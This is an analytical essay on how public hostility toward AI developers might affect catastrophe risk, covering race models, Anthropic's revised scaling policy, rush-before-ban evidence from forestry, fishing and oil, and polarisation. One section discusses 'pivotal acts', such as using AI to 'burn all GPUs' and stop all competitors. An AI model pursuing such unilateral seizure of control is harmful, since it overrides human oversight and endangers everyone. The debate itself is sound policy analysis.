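These percentages are not forecasts. In the model, precautions always slow a team down, and there are no customers or regulators to reward them. The teams also differ only in capability, not in their willingness to take risks. For Alexander's argument to hold, some companies must also be more careful than others would be in the same position.

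### How different the companies have to be

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a cautious company has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it builds superintelligence first, and its rival has a 25% chance. Each year of delay gives researchers time to cut either figure by a twentieth. If public pressure delays superintelligence by four years but lets the rival build it first, the risk is 25% × 0.95⁴, or about 20%. That is about twice the risk without pressure. The delay would have to last about 18 years to bring the rival's risk down to 10%.

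| Cautious company's risk | Rival's risk | Cut in risk per year of delay | Rival's risk after four years | Delay needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 5% | 20% | 18 years |
| 10% | 25% | 15% | 13% | 5.6 years |
| 20% | 25% | 5% | 20% | 4.4 years |
| 20% | 25% | 15% | 13% | 1.4 years |

If safety research progresses faster, cutting the risk by 15% a year, a delay of under six years is enough. If the two companies differ little, with risks of 20% and 25%, a little over four years is enough even at the slower rate. The argument therefore depends mostly on how different the companies are. The length of the delay also matters. At the slower rate, Alexander's alternative of a thirty-year delay would reduce the rival's risk from 25% to about 5%.

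Pressure may also leave the order of the companies unchanged. Suppose a campaign delays every company by one year and reduces the risk by a twentieth. If the cautious company keeps its lead, the risk falls from 10% to 9.5%, but if the rival overtakes it, the risk is almost 24%. A chance of only about 3.5% that the rival overtakes it cancels the benefit. If the cautious company's risk is instead 20% before the campaign and the rival's is 25%, the campaign still reduces the overall risk as long as that chance is below about 21%.

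### Anthropic's broken pledge and its later delay

Anthropic's leaders accept much of this reasoning. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), describes a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

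Anthropic admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen", and no careful company had yet lost its lead by pausing. The change is therefore evidence of what Anthropic's leaders expect, and they have an interest in believing an argument that frees them from an expensive promise.

The old pledge was also weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, that it always had an escape clause. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could do so if any competitor was about to reach one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already thought a pause unlikely, but they argue that an actual pause would have been a credible signal that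 Anthropic considered the risks serious, and might have led others to act. Alexander's argument leaves out this possible benefit of one developer slowing down on its own.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That promise lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead, so, as in the race model, a bigger lead allows more caution. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk and Anthropic has not yet matched them.

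Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic slowed down anyway. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and might wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety and security by January. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that an incident had prompted the decision. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) adds that smaller experiments would continue and make up for some of the lost time. Hours later, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

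Six weeks is a substantial delay in this industry. Amodei estimates that leading American companies are often only a few months apart (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). If Anthropic's nearest rival was three months behind, the delay gave up half its lead. However, Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. In a defence of the company, Amodei said it had also held back its Mythos model for four months (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). He called the later delays costly (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), but a company that can withstand several months of delay is less fragile than Alexander's argument suggests.

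Alexander seems to have been right about where some of the criticism would fall. More than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, according to Nolan, and days earlier a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that the company was not a safe AI lab. The protesters wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. Such a ban would also restrict Anthropic's rivals. Most of the wider backlash, including the opposition to data centres, is less focused on particular developers.

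### How close the followers are

If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones might slow down too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American companies. Chinese developers train on the answers of American models, copy proven methods, and read American researchers' posts. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change.

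Restricting the computing power of American developers would reduce their lead more, but the author doubts that they would lose all of it. Each improvement in AI needs several times as much computing power as the last, so losing a large share of their chips would set them back less than it seems, and China is also short of chips.

This reasoning makes an American slowdown look safer, but only if the leading companies slow down together. If Anthropic alone waits, Chinese developers can still learn from OpenAI and Google. Developers who publish their model weights will also keep supplying anyone who wants a model without a careful company's restrictions.

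The short gaps also make it less important who finishes first. Suppose the companies with risks of 10% and 25% both build superintelligence within a few months of each other, and neither system affects the other's risk. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.9 × 0.75), or 32.5%, whichever company comes first. The order matters only if the first company can use its system to prevent or contain the second one's mistakes. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. But a three-month lead is too short if the defence takes a year to build.

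### Whether the cautious companies are safer

Nobody can measure whether a developer's chance of causing a catastrophe is 10% or 25%. In a post about its new policy, Anthropic (2026) said that its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low. But the tests are too limited to show that the risk is high, and a long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results. If Anthropic cannot determine the risk with full access to its own models, outsiders have little hope of comparing the risks from two companies.

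Outsiders can compare procedures more easily. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports, which also cover some models that it uses only internally. Williams and Freund thought no other leading developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. But Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and, in most cases, decides what to leave out without an independent check. Mathur reports that it also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That could be a sign of unusual diligence, or of how insecure even a careful company had been. (Amodei said the number was typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry.)

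Reputations also go out of date. In 2022 Alexander counted OpenAI among the companies that took safety seriously, and he already expected Anthropic to lose its way eventually. Several prominent safety researchers have since broken with Anthropic. Developers probably still differ somewhat, because a careless company would not move more than 100 employees to safety and security work. But a large gap like the one between 10% and 25% is an assumption, and people who work for the supposedly safer company have a reason to make it.

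### Whether careful companies speed up the race

People who worried about AI helped start the race to build it. In the same Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander described how DeepMind's founders included an early advocate of AI safety, how OpenAI's creation probably began a race against DeepMind, and how some of OpenAI's safety researchers left to found Anthropic. In the race model, with the same assumptions as before, going from two teams to three raises the average chance of disaster from 67% to 75%. The new team would have to be much more careful than the others, or make them more careful, to offset that increase.

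Amodei admits that leading "also accelerates the field". He defends this with what he calls a race to the top, in which a successful company shows that responsible practices are possible and competitors copy them. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few people do this, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

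The safety policies are his best evidence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have followed it, but they worry that companies which copied Anthropic's commitments will now use its retreat as an excuse to weaken their own. If competitors copy its technical advances as well, slowing Anthropic would slow them too, and pressure on the careful leader would do less harm than Alexander feared.

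### Rules that bind every developer

Laws can slow all the companies in a country without changing which one leads. In the illustration, a four-year delay that kept the cautious company in front would reduce the risk from 10% to about 8%, instead of raising it to 20%. Alexander recognized this in 2022, when he suggested a law that would let only three large companies research AGI, and make them do it slowly and carefully. As something of a libertarian, he hated the idea, but he would have accepted it if nothing else worked. He also thought privacy rules could slow everyone by limiting training data.

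Amodei now wants laws too. According to Nolan, he proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. The difference may roughly reflect how much less cautious its leaders think they must be while their rivals are free to hurry. It also gives Anthropic a commercial reason to want the law, though that does not make the law bad.

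Williams and Freund argue that if collective action really is the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. In February the company blamed slow progress partly on an anti-regulatory political climate. Public hostility could help change that climate. Anger that drives staff or customers away from a careful company could therefore also lead to a law that stops others from overtaking it, but the company might lose its lead before the law passes.

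Slowing foreign competitors as well would take an international agreement. Alexander thought an agreement with China sounded very hard, but when policy researchers asked him whether it was harder than making superintelligence safe, he conceded the point. Grace adds that if only fear of China stops the United States from restricting AI, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down, since the United States would accept.

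### Grace's doubts about the prize

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, questions whether winning the race is worth much. The fact that developers are racing doesn't prove that racing is in their interests. She imagines several cities, each hauling a huge wooden horse through its gates before its enemies do. The horses may contain treasure or enemy soldiers, so seeing another city pull one in is a poor reason to pull in a bigger one.

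If nobody knows how to control superintelligence, a cautious winner is only slightly safer than a careless one. Suppose the chances of catastrophe are 90% and 95%, respectively. Even if each year of delay cuts the risk by only a twentieth, about one year makes up for losing the cautious leader. Alexander's argument is strongest when safety is difficult enough for care to matter but easy enough for a careful company to succeed.

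When Grace discussed this with friends, some replied that the winner's values would still matter, because a foolish or hostile winner could impose bad values permanently. She thought almost any group of people with access to such intelligence would have a similar chance of creating a good future. Her friends' reply is hard to dismiss if the catastrophe is a permanent seizure of power, since the danger then depends largely on who wins. And even if racing is a mistake, a company's rivals may keep racing after it stops.

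### If the work moves to governments

Some critics of the campaign to slow AI fear that governments will take over its development from companies. They argue that if activists convince American leaders that AI will decide humanity's future and is too dangerous to leave to private firms, the government will develop it for military purposes, as it has done with other powerful technologies over the past century, rather than regulate it to a halt. A military programme would have no customers to lose, and its staff would find it harder to protest in public.

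A government that merged several companies into one programme could raise or lower the risk. The merger would reduce the number of competitors, and a longer lead might give the programme more time to work on safety. But if China responded with its own programme, the two governments might fear defeat far more than rival companies do. Putting superintelligence under the control of a few officials would also make it easier for them to seize power permanently.

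Whether a public backlash leads to a military programme depends on what the public says. Warnings that whoever builds superintelligence could rule the world might give generals a new reason to want it, but complaints about electricity bills would not. Officials who believed those warnings could restrict commercial AI while exempting their own.

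## How expected restrictions can make developers hurry or take irreversible steps

Public hostility can affect AI developers before it leads to any law. A company that expects the government to stop it next year has a reason to finish this year. It might skip tests that would run past the deadline, act without telling anyone who could object, or do something that no later law can reverse. Economists have found landowners, fishers and oil producers rushing to act before expected restrictions took effect. There is much less evidence about AI developers, and some of it suggests the opposite.

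### When it pays to hurry

A small model with invented numbers shows when a threat would make a developer rush. Suppose a company has a powerful new system almost ready. Launching it now is worth 70 to the company. Launching it after two more years of safety work is worth 90, because customers will trust it more and it will cause fewer expensive accidents. But a ban may arrive during those two years and leave the company with nothing. If the yearly rate at which a ban might arrive is *h*, the chance of getting through two years without one is exp(−2*h*), so waiting is worth

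90 × exp(−2*h*).

This is more than 70 when *h* is below about 12.6% a year, or roughly a 22% chance of a ban within the two years. If the threat is greater, the company does better by launching now.

If regulators also stop 30% of the launches that skip the safety work, launching now is worth only 49 on average, so the company will keep waiting until *h* reaches about 30%.

The same threat has the opposite effect on a project that nobody has started. Suppose it would cost 60 and take three years to reach a launch worth 70. The company would make a profit of 10 if it were sure of being allowed to launch, but a ban would waste the whole 60. It therefore drops the plan once *h* passes about 5%. (If it could add two years of safety work at the end and earn 90, it would drop the plan at about 8%.)

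| Yearly rate of a ban | Launch now | Launch now, if regulators stop 30% of unsafe launches | Wait two years | Profit from starting a new project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70 | 49 | 90 | 10 |
| 5% | 70 | 49 | 81 | 0 |
| 10% | 70 | 49 | 74 | −8 |
| 20% | 70 | 49 | 60 | −22 |
| 40% | 70 | 49 | 40 | −39 |

Most people who worry about catastrophe would welcome a 10% threat of restrictions, because the company abandons the new project and completes the safety work on its nearly finished system. At 20%, it still abandons the new project but launches the nearly finished system two years early, unless regulators are also stopping unsafe launches.

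A slightly stronger backlash can therefore make a catastrophe much more likely. Suppose an early launch has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a later one has a 4% chance. When *h* is 10%, the company waits and the risk is about 3.3%, since a ban might still prevent the launch. When *h* is 15%, the company launches now and the risk is 10%. This example leaves out the new projects that the threat of a ban deters, which might be more dangerous than the system that comes out early.

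The model assumes that a ban would not affect a system already on the market. If the government could also switch off launched systems, a company that hurried would earn money only until the ban, so it would have much less reason to hurry. Fear of rivals, as in the race model, would make waiting less attractive at every level of threat.

### Landowners who cut down their trees

The best-known evidence of an anticipatory rush comes from the pine forests of North Carolina. The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 forbids landowners to harm an endangered animal or damage its habitat, but it restricts only land where such an animal already lives. The red-cockaded woodpecker usually nests in pines more than 70 years old. An owner with old pines and no woodpeckers could legally cut the trees down, but woodpeckers might move in if the owner waited. Protecting enough forest for a single colony could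 cost an owner $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber.

Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act*, worked out when an owner would gain by cutting early. Call the chance that woodpeckers move in *g*, and the chance that the government then finds them *d*. The timber is worth *B*, the land would earn *A* under the restrictions, and cutting the trees too young costs *C*. The owner should cut early if

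*g* × *d* × (*B* − *A*) > *C*.

Hurrying is advantageous when the chance of a restriction, multiplied by the loss it would cause, is greater than the loss from hurrying. A developer deciding whether to finish its safety tests faces much the same calculation.

They tested this on 1,199 privately owned plots that the US Forest Service had surveyed in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90. They counted the woodpecker colonies near each plot and allowed for the age, type and value of the trees. They estimated that owners with no colonies within 15 miles would cut a 50-year-old stand 44.1% of the time, compared with 50.9% for owners with 171 colonies, the average in the part of the state with the most woodpeckers. Owners with 171 colonies nearby also cut their trees about 3.3 years younger than owners with seven.

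Most owners probably changed nothing. Lueck and Michael point out that if just a tenth of them cut their trees at 40 years instead of 70, the average would fall by three years. Even so, the early cutting may have destroyed enough forest for 25 to 76 colonies, in a state with about a thousand. The evidence has limits, because nobody recorded the owners' reasons, and the results for colonies within five miles were not statistically significant. (The law may already have protected some of the closest plots, which would hide part of the effect.)

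Companies may respond to such threats more than individuals do. *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act* (Michael, 1998) found that industrial landowners cut more trees when woodpeckers were likely to move onto their land, but other private owners did not. AI developers resemble the industrial owners because they have lawyers and analysts whose job is to notice coming restrictions.

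Public notice of a possible restriction can prompt landowners to act before it takes effect. Reason's *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006) describes how residents of Boiling Spring Lakes, North Carolina, began cutting down their mature pines after the government told them it was mapping woodpecker habitat. *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* (List, Margolis and Osgood, 2006) examines land around Tucson, Arizona, where the government had proposed protecting the habitat of a small owl, and estimates that the expected rules led owners to develop their land roughly a year sooner.

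### Fishers who already had every reason to hurry

People sometimes argue that AI developers can't speed up because they are already going as fast as they can. Fishing crews in the open ocean might seem to be in the same position. No one owns the fish, so each crew has a reason to catch as many as it can before the others do, whether or not anyone is planning a ban.

Fishing crews in the Pacific hurried to fish before a ban took effect. *The blue paradox* (McDermott, Meng and colleagues, 2019) used satellite data to follow boats around the Phoenix Islands, in an area about the size of California. People began searching online for news of a closure in September 2013, and the government of Kiribati closed the waters to commercial fishing on January 1, 2015. Before September 2013, boats fished there about as much as they did around Kiribati's other islands. Over the 16 months before the closure,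 the expected ban increased fishing in the future reserve by 130%, while fishing around the other islands hardly changed. The extra fishing cancelled out the first year and a half of the ban.

After the closure, fishing in the reserve fell almost to zero, so a long ban would eventually make up for the damage done by the rush that preceded it. A ban on dangerous AI might do the same. But fish stocks can recover from a bad year, whereas if a rush to build AI caused a catastrophe, the ban that followed might never make up for it.

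Developers may also find it harder than fishers to speed up. A captain can sail in from other waters, but factory output limits how many advanced chips a company can quickly get. The company could still move chips and researchers from safety testing to training. This would bring the launch forward by only a few weeks or months, and all the time saved would come out of safety work.

### The green paradox

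The economist Hans-Werner Sinn saw a similar problem in climate policy, which he called the green paradox. An oil producer can sell a barrel now or leave it in the ground to sell later. If it expects governments to restrict oil in the future, later sales become less valuable, so it pumps more now. The price falls and people burn more oil. A law intended to reduce emissions therefore increases them until it takes effect. *The Green Paradox*, his book on the subject, went as far as calling this backfire inevitable, according to *Is a green paradox spectre haunting international climate change laws and conventions?*

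Some evidence from oil markets supports him. In 2009 and 2010 the US Congress debated the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have limited the country's greenhouse gas emissions, and people could bet on whether it would pass. *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation* (Norman and Schlenker, 2024) compared the daily odds with the price of oil for delivery up to two years later. When the odds rose, oil prices fell, as they would if producers planned to sell more before the limits took effect. The link was stronger on days of major political news, and changes in the odds were not linked to price changes the day before. That makes it less likely that oil prices were moving the odds.

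The estimated effect was small. Norman and Schlenker calculate that passing the bill would have increased the world's current oil consumption by 2% (their earlier draft gave 2–4%). The bill never became law, but the debate may have made the world use about one extra day's worth of oil.

*Green Expectations* (Lemoine 2017) found that coal prices rose when the Senate's climate effort collapsed in April 2010, which suggests that the threat of a law had been keeping them down. It estimates that the legislative process may have added more than 12 million tons of carbon dioxide, or about 0.2% of annual US emissions. Norman and Schlenker are cautious about relying on the week of the collapse, because the Deepwater Horizon oil spill was unfolding at the same time. In a 2013 draft, Lemoine also concluded that the bill would eventually have reduced total emissions if it had passed.

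Evidence on investment points in the opposite direction. Bogmans, Pescatori and Prifti (2023), in *The Impact of Climate Policy on Oil and Gas Investment*, studied 117 oil and gas companies that together produce about 40% of the world's oil. They measured each company's exposure to climate policy by analysing what its executives discussed with investors. Companies invested less as their exposure increased. They estimate that climate policy reduced investment in finding and producing oil and gas by 6.5% between 2015 and 2019. Uncertainty about future policy also reduced investment.

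Bogmans and colleagues explain that a new oil field takes years to pay for itself, so a company that expects demand to fall has a reason to start building less right away. Both findings can be true, because a producer may sell oil from its existing wells faster and also decide not to drill new ones. Similarly, the company in the illustration rushes out a nearly finished system and abandons a new one.

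Which effect is greater depends partly on how long people have to prepare. Bogmans and colleagues describe earlier work by Bauer and others, who simulated carbon taxes that governments announced in advance. In these simulations, the fall in investment usually outweighed the rush to sell, except when governments introduced the tax slowly and after a long delay.

AI developers have both kinds of asset. A data centre is like a new oil field, since it is expensive and takes years to pay back. A trained model is more like oil that is ready to pump. The company has already paid for it, and it will lose much of its value within a year or so as better models appear. A growing threat of restrictions might therefore reduce investment in data centres while making companies more eager to sell the models they have. The comparison is imperfect, though, because launching a model early doesn't use up a fixed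 supply.

### Looking for a rush in AI

There is no public record of a leading AI developer launching a model early because it feared a public backlash. The evidence so far consists of a rush that had a different cause, behavior that is consistent with rushing but has better explanations, and predictions about what developers might do.

The industry's clearest rush came in 2023, when Chinese internet companies ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia AI chips because they feared that the United States would tighten its export controls. It did so that October. The threat came from security officials and had little to do with public anger, but the rush shows that AI companies, like landowners, will act before a restriction if they can store what they expect to lose.

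The European Union's AI Act gave developers a similar chance to delay regulation by launching models early. It placed new duties on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, from August 2, 2025, but gave developers two extra years to comply for models launched before that date. If developers were eager to escape regulation, some should have hurried to launch in July. OpenAI launched GPT-5, its most important model of the year, on August 7. This is a weak test, because the duties mostly involved documents and risk assessments, and regulators could not impose fines for another year. A ban would restrict developers much more, so they might still hurry to avoid one.

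Some developers have also found ways around local permits. Elon Musk's company xAI needed more electricity for its new data centre in Memphis than the local grid could supply, so it brought in gas turbines. It ran them before it had an air-quality permit, arguing that temporary turbines did not need one. In July 2025 the county granted a permit for 15 turbines. A company that generates its own power depends less on utilities and their regulators, so more developers might do this as local opposition grows. But xAI seems mainly to have wanted its data centre running quickly, and the turbines themselves provoked much of the local hostility.

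Companies can also skip a public launch and use a model only among their own staff. Anthropic's risk reports cover some such models, so the practice is well documented. Keeping a model internal could protect a developer from angry customers and from rules that apply only to products on sale. It could also be a sensible precaution, as Anthropic said it was when it held back Mythos. In either case, the model can still help build more capable ones. No developer has publicly said it kept a model internal to avoid a backlash, but a developer that did so would have little reason to admit it.

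A strict enough ban might push developers to work in secret, but this remains hypothetical, and the largest projects would be hard to hide. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips and as much electricity as a town, which power companies would notice and satellite images would show. A small group could more easily hide its work on better algorithms.

When a developer hurries, the obvious alternative to fear of restrictions as an explanation is commercial competition. In May 2024 OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model the day before Google's annual developer conference, though no law was about to stop the launch. Some employees later complained that the company had squeezed the safety testing into about a week. Launches would cluster just before new rules took effect if fear of restrictions were the main cause of rushing, and around rivals' launches, as this one did, if competition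 were.

Recent events also offer some evidence against a rush. In November 2026, when opponents of data centres won nearly all their local ballot contests, Anthropic postponed its next model by at least six weeks. The company may have had other reasons for the delay, but it did not respond to growing public anger by hurrying.

If a backlash is causing a rush anywhere, it is probably in applications to build data centres. Developers there face a real threat of local restrictions, and they often keep the right to finish a building once they have permission to start. They therefore have good reason to apply before a county votes on a moratorium, as the landowners near Tucson did when they expected new rules. Such a rush would increase the supply of computing power, but it would not necessarily lead anyone to cut safety tests.

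### Publishing a model's weights

A company that publishes its model weights cannot take them back. In February 2023, Meta began sharing the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. Meta could ask websites to remove the files, but it could not delete copies already downloaded. If researchers later discover that a published model can help someone make a weapon, the developer cannot repair those copies, and their owners can cheaply retrain the model to ignore its safety restrictions. A government could make it a crime to keep a copy, but it would struggle to find them all.

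Publishing weights is therefore the closest AI equivalent to cutting down a tree before the woodpeckers arrive. An executive who expected a ban on publication might publish while it was still legal. An employee who thought the government was about to seize or suppress a model might leak it, and supporters of open models could store copies in advance. There is no public record of anyone publishing or leaking a leading model for this reason.

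Most leading companies also have a strong reason not to publish their weights. The landowners who cut their trees could sell the timber, but a company that publishes its weights gives its product away. A company that fears restrictions and has an expensive private model would probably prefer to sell as much access to it as possible. Publication makes more sense for a company that earns its money elsewhere or wants to weaken the market leaders. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained in 2024 that he did not want his company to depend on a competitor's closed model. Public hostility could even discourage publication if companies fear that courts will hold them responsible for what strangers do with the weights.

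Employees and idealists are harder to predict. A researcher who believes that everyone has a right to powerful AI might leak a model's weights before an expected ban, thinking it was the last chance to share them, and wouldn't care about lost revenue. One such person with access to the weights would be enough, so a leak is one of the few irreversible steps that a company could fail to prevent.

### Acting alone to stop everyone else

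In the most extreme version of the rush, a developer uses its AI to stop all its competitors before anyone can stop the developer. Some people in the AI safety community call this a pivotal act, meaning a single action that moves humanity off a dangerous path. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, gives the example of using AI to "burn all GPUs", the chips developers need to train their models. He thinks nothing gentler would work, because even if one careful company made its own AI safe, another company could destroy the world a few months later.

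The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued against such plans in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He thought an institution would harm itself merely by intending to shut down every other project by force. In a second essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he argued that this intention could also make a race worse. If a company planned to burn the world's GPUs, its rivals would fear that it would destroy the world by mistake, and they would become more desperate to "get there first" and carry out a pivotal act of their own.

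Such a company would also have to hire people willing to break property laws and cross national borders to attack other companies. Critch pointed out that its chief executive could hardly trust them. An employee with a different idea of the greater good might copy the AI onto a thumb drive and use it against the company.

He preferred what he called a pivotal process, in which many companies and governments gradually make the change, each doing part of it. For example, they might make the internet much more secure and install devices that could disable any computers running a rogue AI. No one would then have to fear that a single group was about to take over.

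Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Critch's proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He said someone would have to monitor every computer in the world and decide what to do about countries that refused. He had chosen "burn all GPUs" as his example so that people would notice how alarming any adequate plan would be. Critch admitted that his proposal involved enormous coordination problems, and he did not claim that humanity would solve them. His argument depends only on the claim that openly planning to act alone makes others more afraid, which seems likely whether or not a better plan exists.

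A backlash could make a pivotal act more tempting. Suppose a group believes that its AI has a 50% chance of saving the world if it acts now, and an 80% chance if it spends two more years on testing. If the group also thinks the public is more than 37.5% likely to shut it down during those two years, acting now gives it better odds of success. Its members could then take a 50% risk with everyone's lives while sincerely believing that waiting would be irresponsible.

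However, this is hypothetical. Critch wrote in 2022 that no successful AI company was planning a pivotal act, at least not on its own, and he gave no example of a rival speeding up because it feared one. Public hostility might also make a pivotal act harder to carry out, because more people will be watching a company that is widely distrusted.

A disaster could give developers a different excuse to hurry. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The public might demand that developers stop, but the developers might answer that they must "rush ahead" to build an AI that can defend against pandemics. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as a possibility and admit that it may be too cynical.

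### Restrictions that give less reason to rush

The rush to cut early seems to have faded. Lueck and Michael (2004) found that North Carolina's landowners did little early cutting in the 1990s. In 1992 the government had drafted guidelines that roughly halved the area an owner had to protect for each woodpecker colony. In 1995 it began offering safe harbour agreements, in which an owner promised to protect a certain number of woodpeckers and the government promised not to further restrict the land if more arrived. The timing suggests that owners stopped rushing because they had less to fear from restrictions, though other things also changed during the decade.

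A government could offer AI developers something similar by promising that a company that delays a launch to finish agreed safety tests could still launch if the model passes, even if stricter rules are introduced in the meantime. In the illustration, that promise would remove the risk of waiting, so the company would wait however great the threat of restrictions. The promise would be hard to make credible because a later government could break it. It would also be dangerous if the tests were poor.

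A law that exempts every model already on the market rewards companies for launching early. If the law applies the same safety standard to old and new models, a company gains little by launching before the deadline. A short gap between announcing a rule and enforcing it would also help, since Kiribati's 16-month gap gave boats plenty of time to fish heavily before enforcement began. But companies need some notice to comply, and public debate can alert them to a rule before lawmakers announce it.

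Much of the current backlash gives developers no such reason to be careful. A county that refuses every data centre affects a company that tests its models for six months just as much as one that tests them for a week. Independent safety standards, which most Americans told Quinnipiac they would support, could affect those two companies very differently.

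## How hostility can divide AI developers into opposing camps

Public hostility may change how AI developers think about safety and the people who advocate for it. If it turned developers against those advocates, a backlash could raise the risk of catastrophe without changing any launch dates, because engineers would stop believing warnings and rival companies would find it harder to trust each other enough to slow down together. People call this polarisation, but they use the word for several different things.

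### What polarisation means

Engineers who mostly wanted AI to develop a little more slowly might come to want either a complete stop or no limits at all, leaving few people in between.

People can also sort into groups, so that their view on one question predicts their view on another. Imagine 100 researchers, of whom 50 worry about human extinction and 50 worry about AI systems that discriminate against minorities. If the two worries are unrelated, about 25 people have both, 25 have neither, 25 worry only about extinction, and 25 worry only about discrimination. Two researchers who disagree about extinction then have an even chance of agreeing about discrimination. If instead the 50 who worry about extinction don't worry about discrimination, and the other 50 do, each worry is as common as before, but people who disagree about one question also disagree about the other.

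Finally, groups can come to dislike and distrust each other even when they disagree about little, as supporters of neighbouring football clubs often do.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) points out that political scientists have long considered sorting a risk factor for destructive conflict. When groups overlap, they contain "surprising validators", people who support an idea that their own side usually rejects. If an engineer at a leading developer wants a stricter safety law, for example, his colleagues may listen to him when they would ignore a protester who said the same thing.

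### How attacks from outside could divide a company

An engineer who hears strangers call his job evil can agree with them and resign, or decide they are wrong. The second is much easier, but it may also lead him to reject milder criticisms he used to accept, such as that his company tests its models too quickly.

Resignations can lower the share of a company's employees who worry about catastrophe, even if nobody changes their mind. If 300 of a company's 1,000 employees are worried and hostile publicity makes 100 of them leave, the share falls from 30% to 22%. If the company replaces those who left with people who know its reputation and don't mind, the share falls to 20%. Miller saw something similar in behaviour genetics, where decades of hostility left the field full of stubborn people.

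Employees who stay may also keep quiet. When a company is under attack, an employee who admits that the critics have a point can seem disloyal. If many employees agree with the critics but say nothing, each will think they are almost alone, and the company will look more united than it is.

Distrust can also make a true warning nearly useless, even when the person who hears it reasons correctly. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous flaw, and an outside researcher then reports one. An honest researcher would report a flaw 80% of the time if it existed and 10% of the time if it didn't. An enemy of the company would report one 80% of the time either way. If the engineer is 90% sure that the researcher is honest, her report should raise his estimate from 20% to 54%. If he thinks there is a 20% chance that she is honest, it should raise his estimate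 to only 23%.

### Oilmen and environmentalists

In his 2022 post, Alexander imagined oil companies and environmentalists belonging to one happy "fossil fuel community" and going to the same parties. He thought people who built AI and people who feared it already lived roughly this way, and he warned about what might happen if the two groups stopped getting along.

Most AI researchers did not work on safety. They were students, academics and open-source contributors, and Alexander thought they felt neutral or positive about those who did. If safety advocates tried as hard as possible to prevent AI research, these researchers might start to see them the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists, "as a hostile faction trying to destroy their way of life". Advocates might still recruit a few, but it would be harder. Advocates could also lose what developers had given them, including well-funded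 safety teams, access to the latest models and a willingness to listen to proposals about how to publish dangerous results.

Comparing AI safety advocates to environmentalists understates what the AI safety community could lose by offending AI researchers. Environmentalists can cut oil use without help from petroleum geologists, because other people build wind farms and write emissions laws. Making advanced AI safe is a branch of AI research, so it needs people with the same skills as those building the systems. But an advocate who thinks no technical solution will arrive in time and wants governments to ban the work has less to lose by offending researchers.

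There is little evidence on whether hostility changes researchers' minds in this way. The best-known possible example is Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, who dismisses fears of extinction. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), Critch recalls that LeCun's views on AI once seemed thoughtful and reasonable. Between about 2015 and 2020, Critch saw many safety advocates being "incredibly rude" to LeCun, online and in private. By 2023 Critch thought LeCun's public opinions about the risks had become much worse, and he blamed LeCun's opponents for much of the change. He feared that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, might change in the same way if the public treated them badly.

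This is one man's impression of LeCun's reasoning. LeCun also has technical reasons for doubting that current methods will lead to human-level AI, and he worked for a company with a commercial interest in light regulation, so he might have said the same things even if no one had been hostile to him.

### Critch's argument about enmity

Critch made a more general case in a March 9 post on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss the dangers of AI. *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* (Critch, 2026) argues that promoting enmity can lead to conflict, and conflict to catastrophe. Groups are more likely to try to destroy each other if they expect to have to than if they expect to reach a deal.

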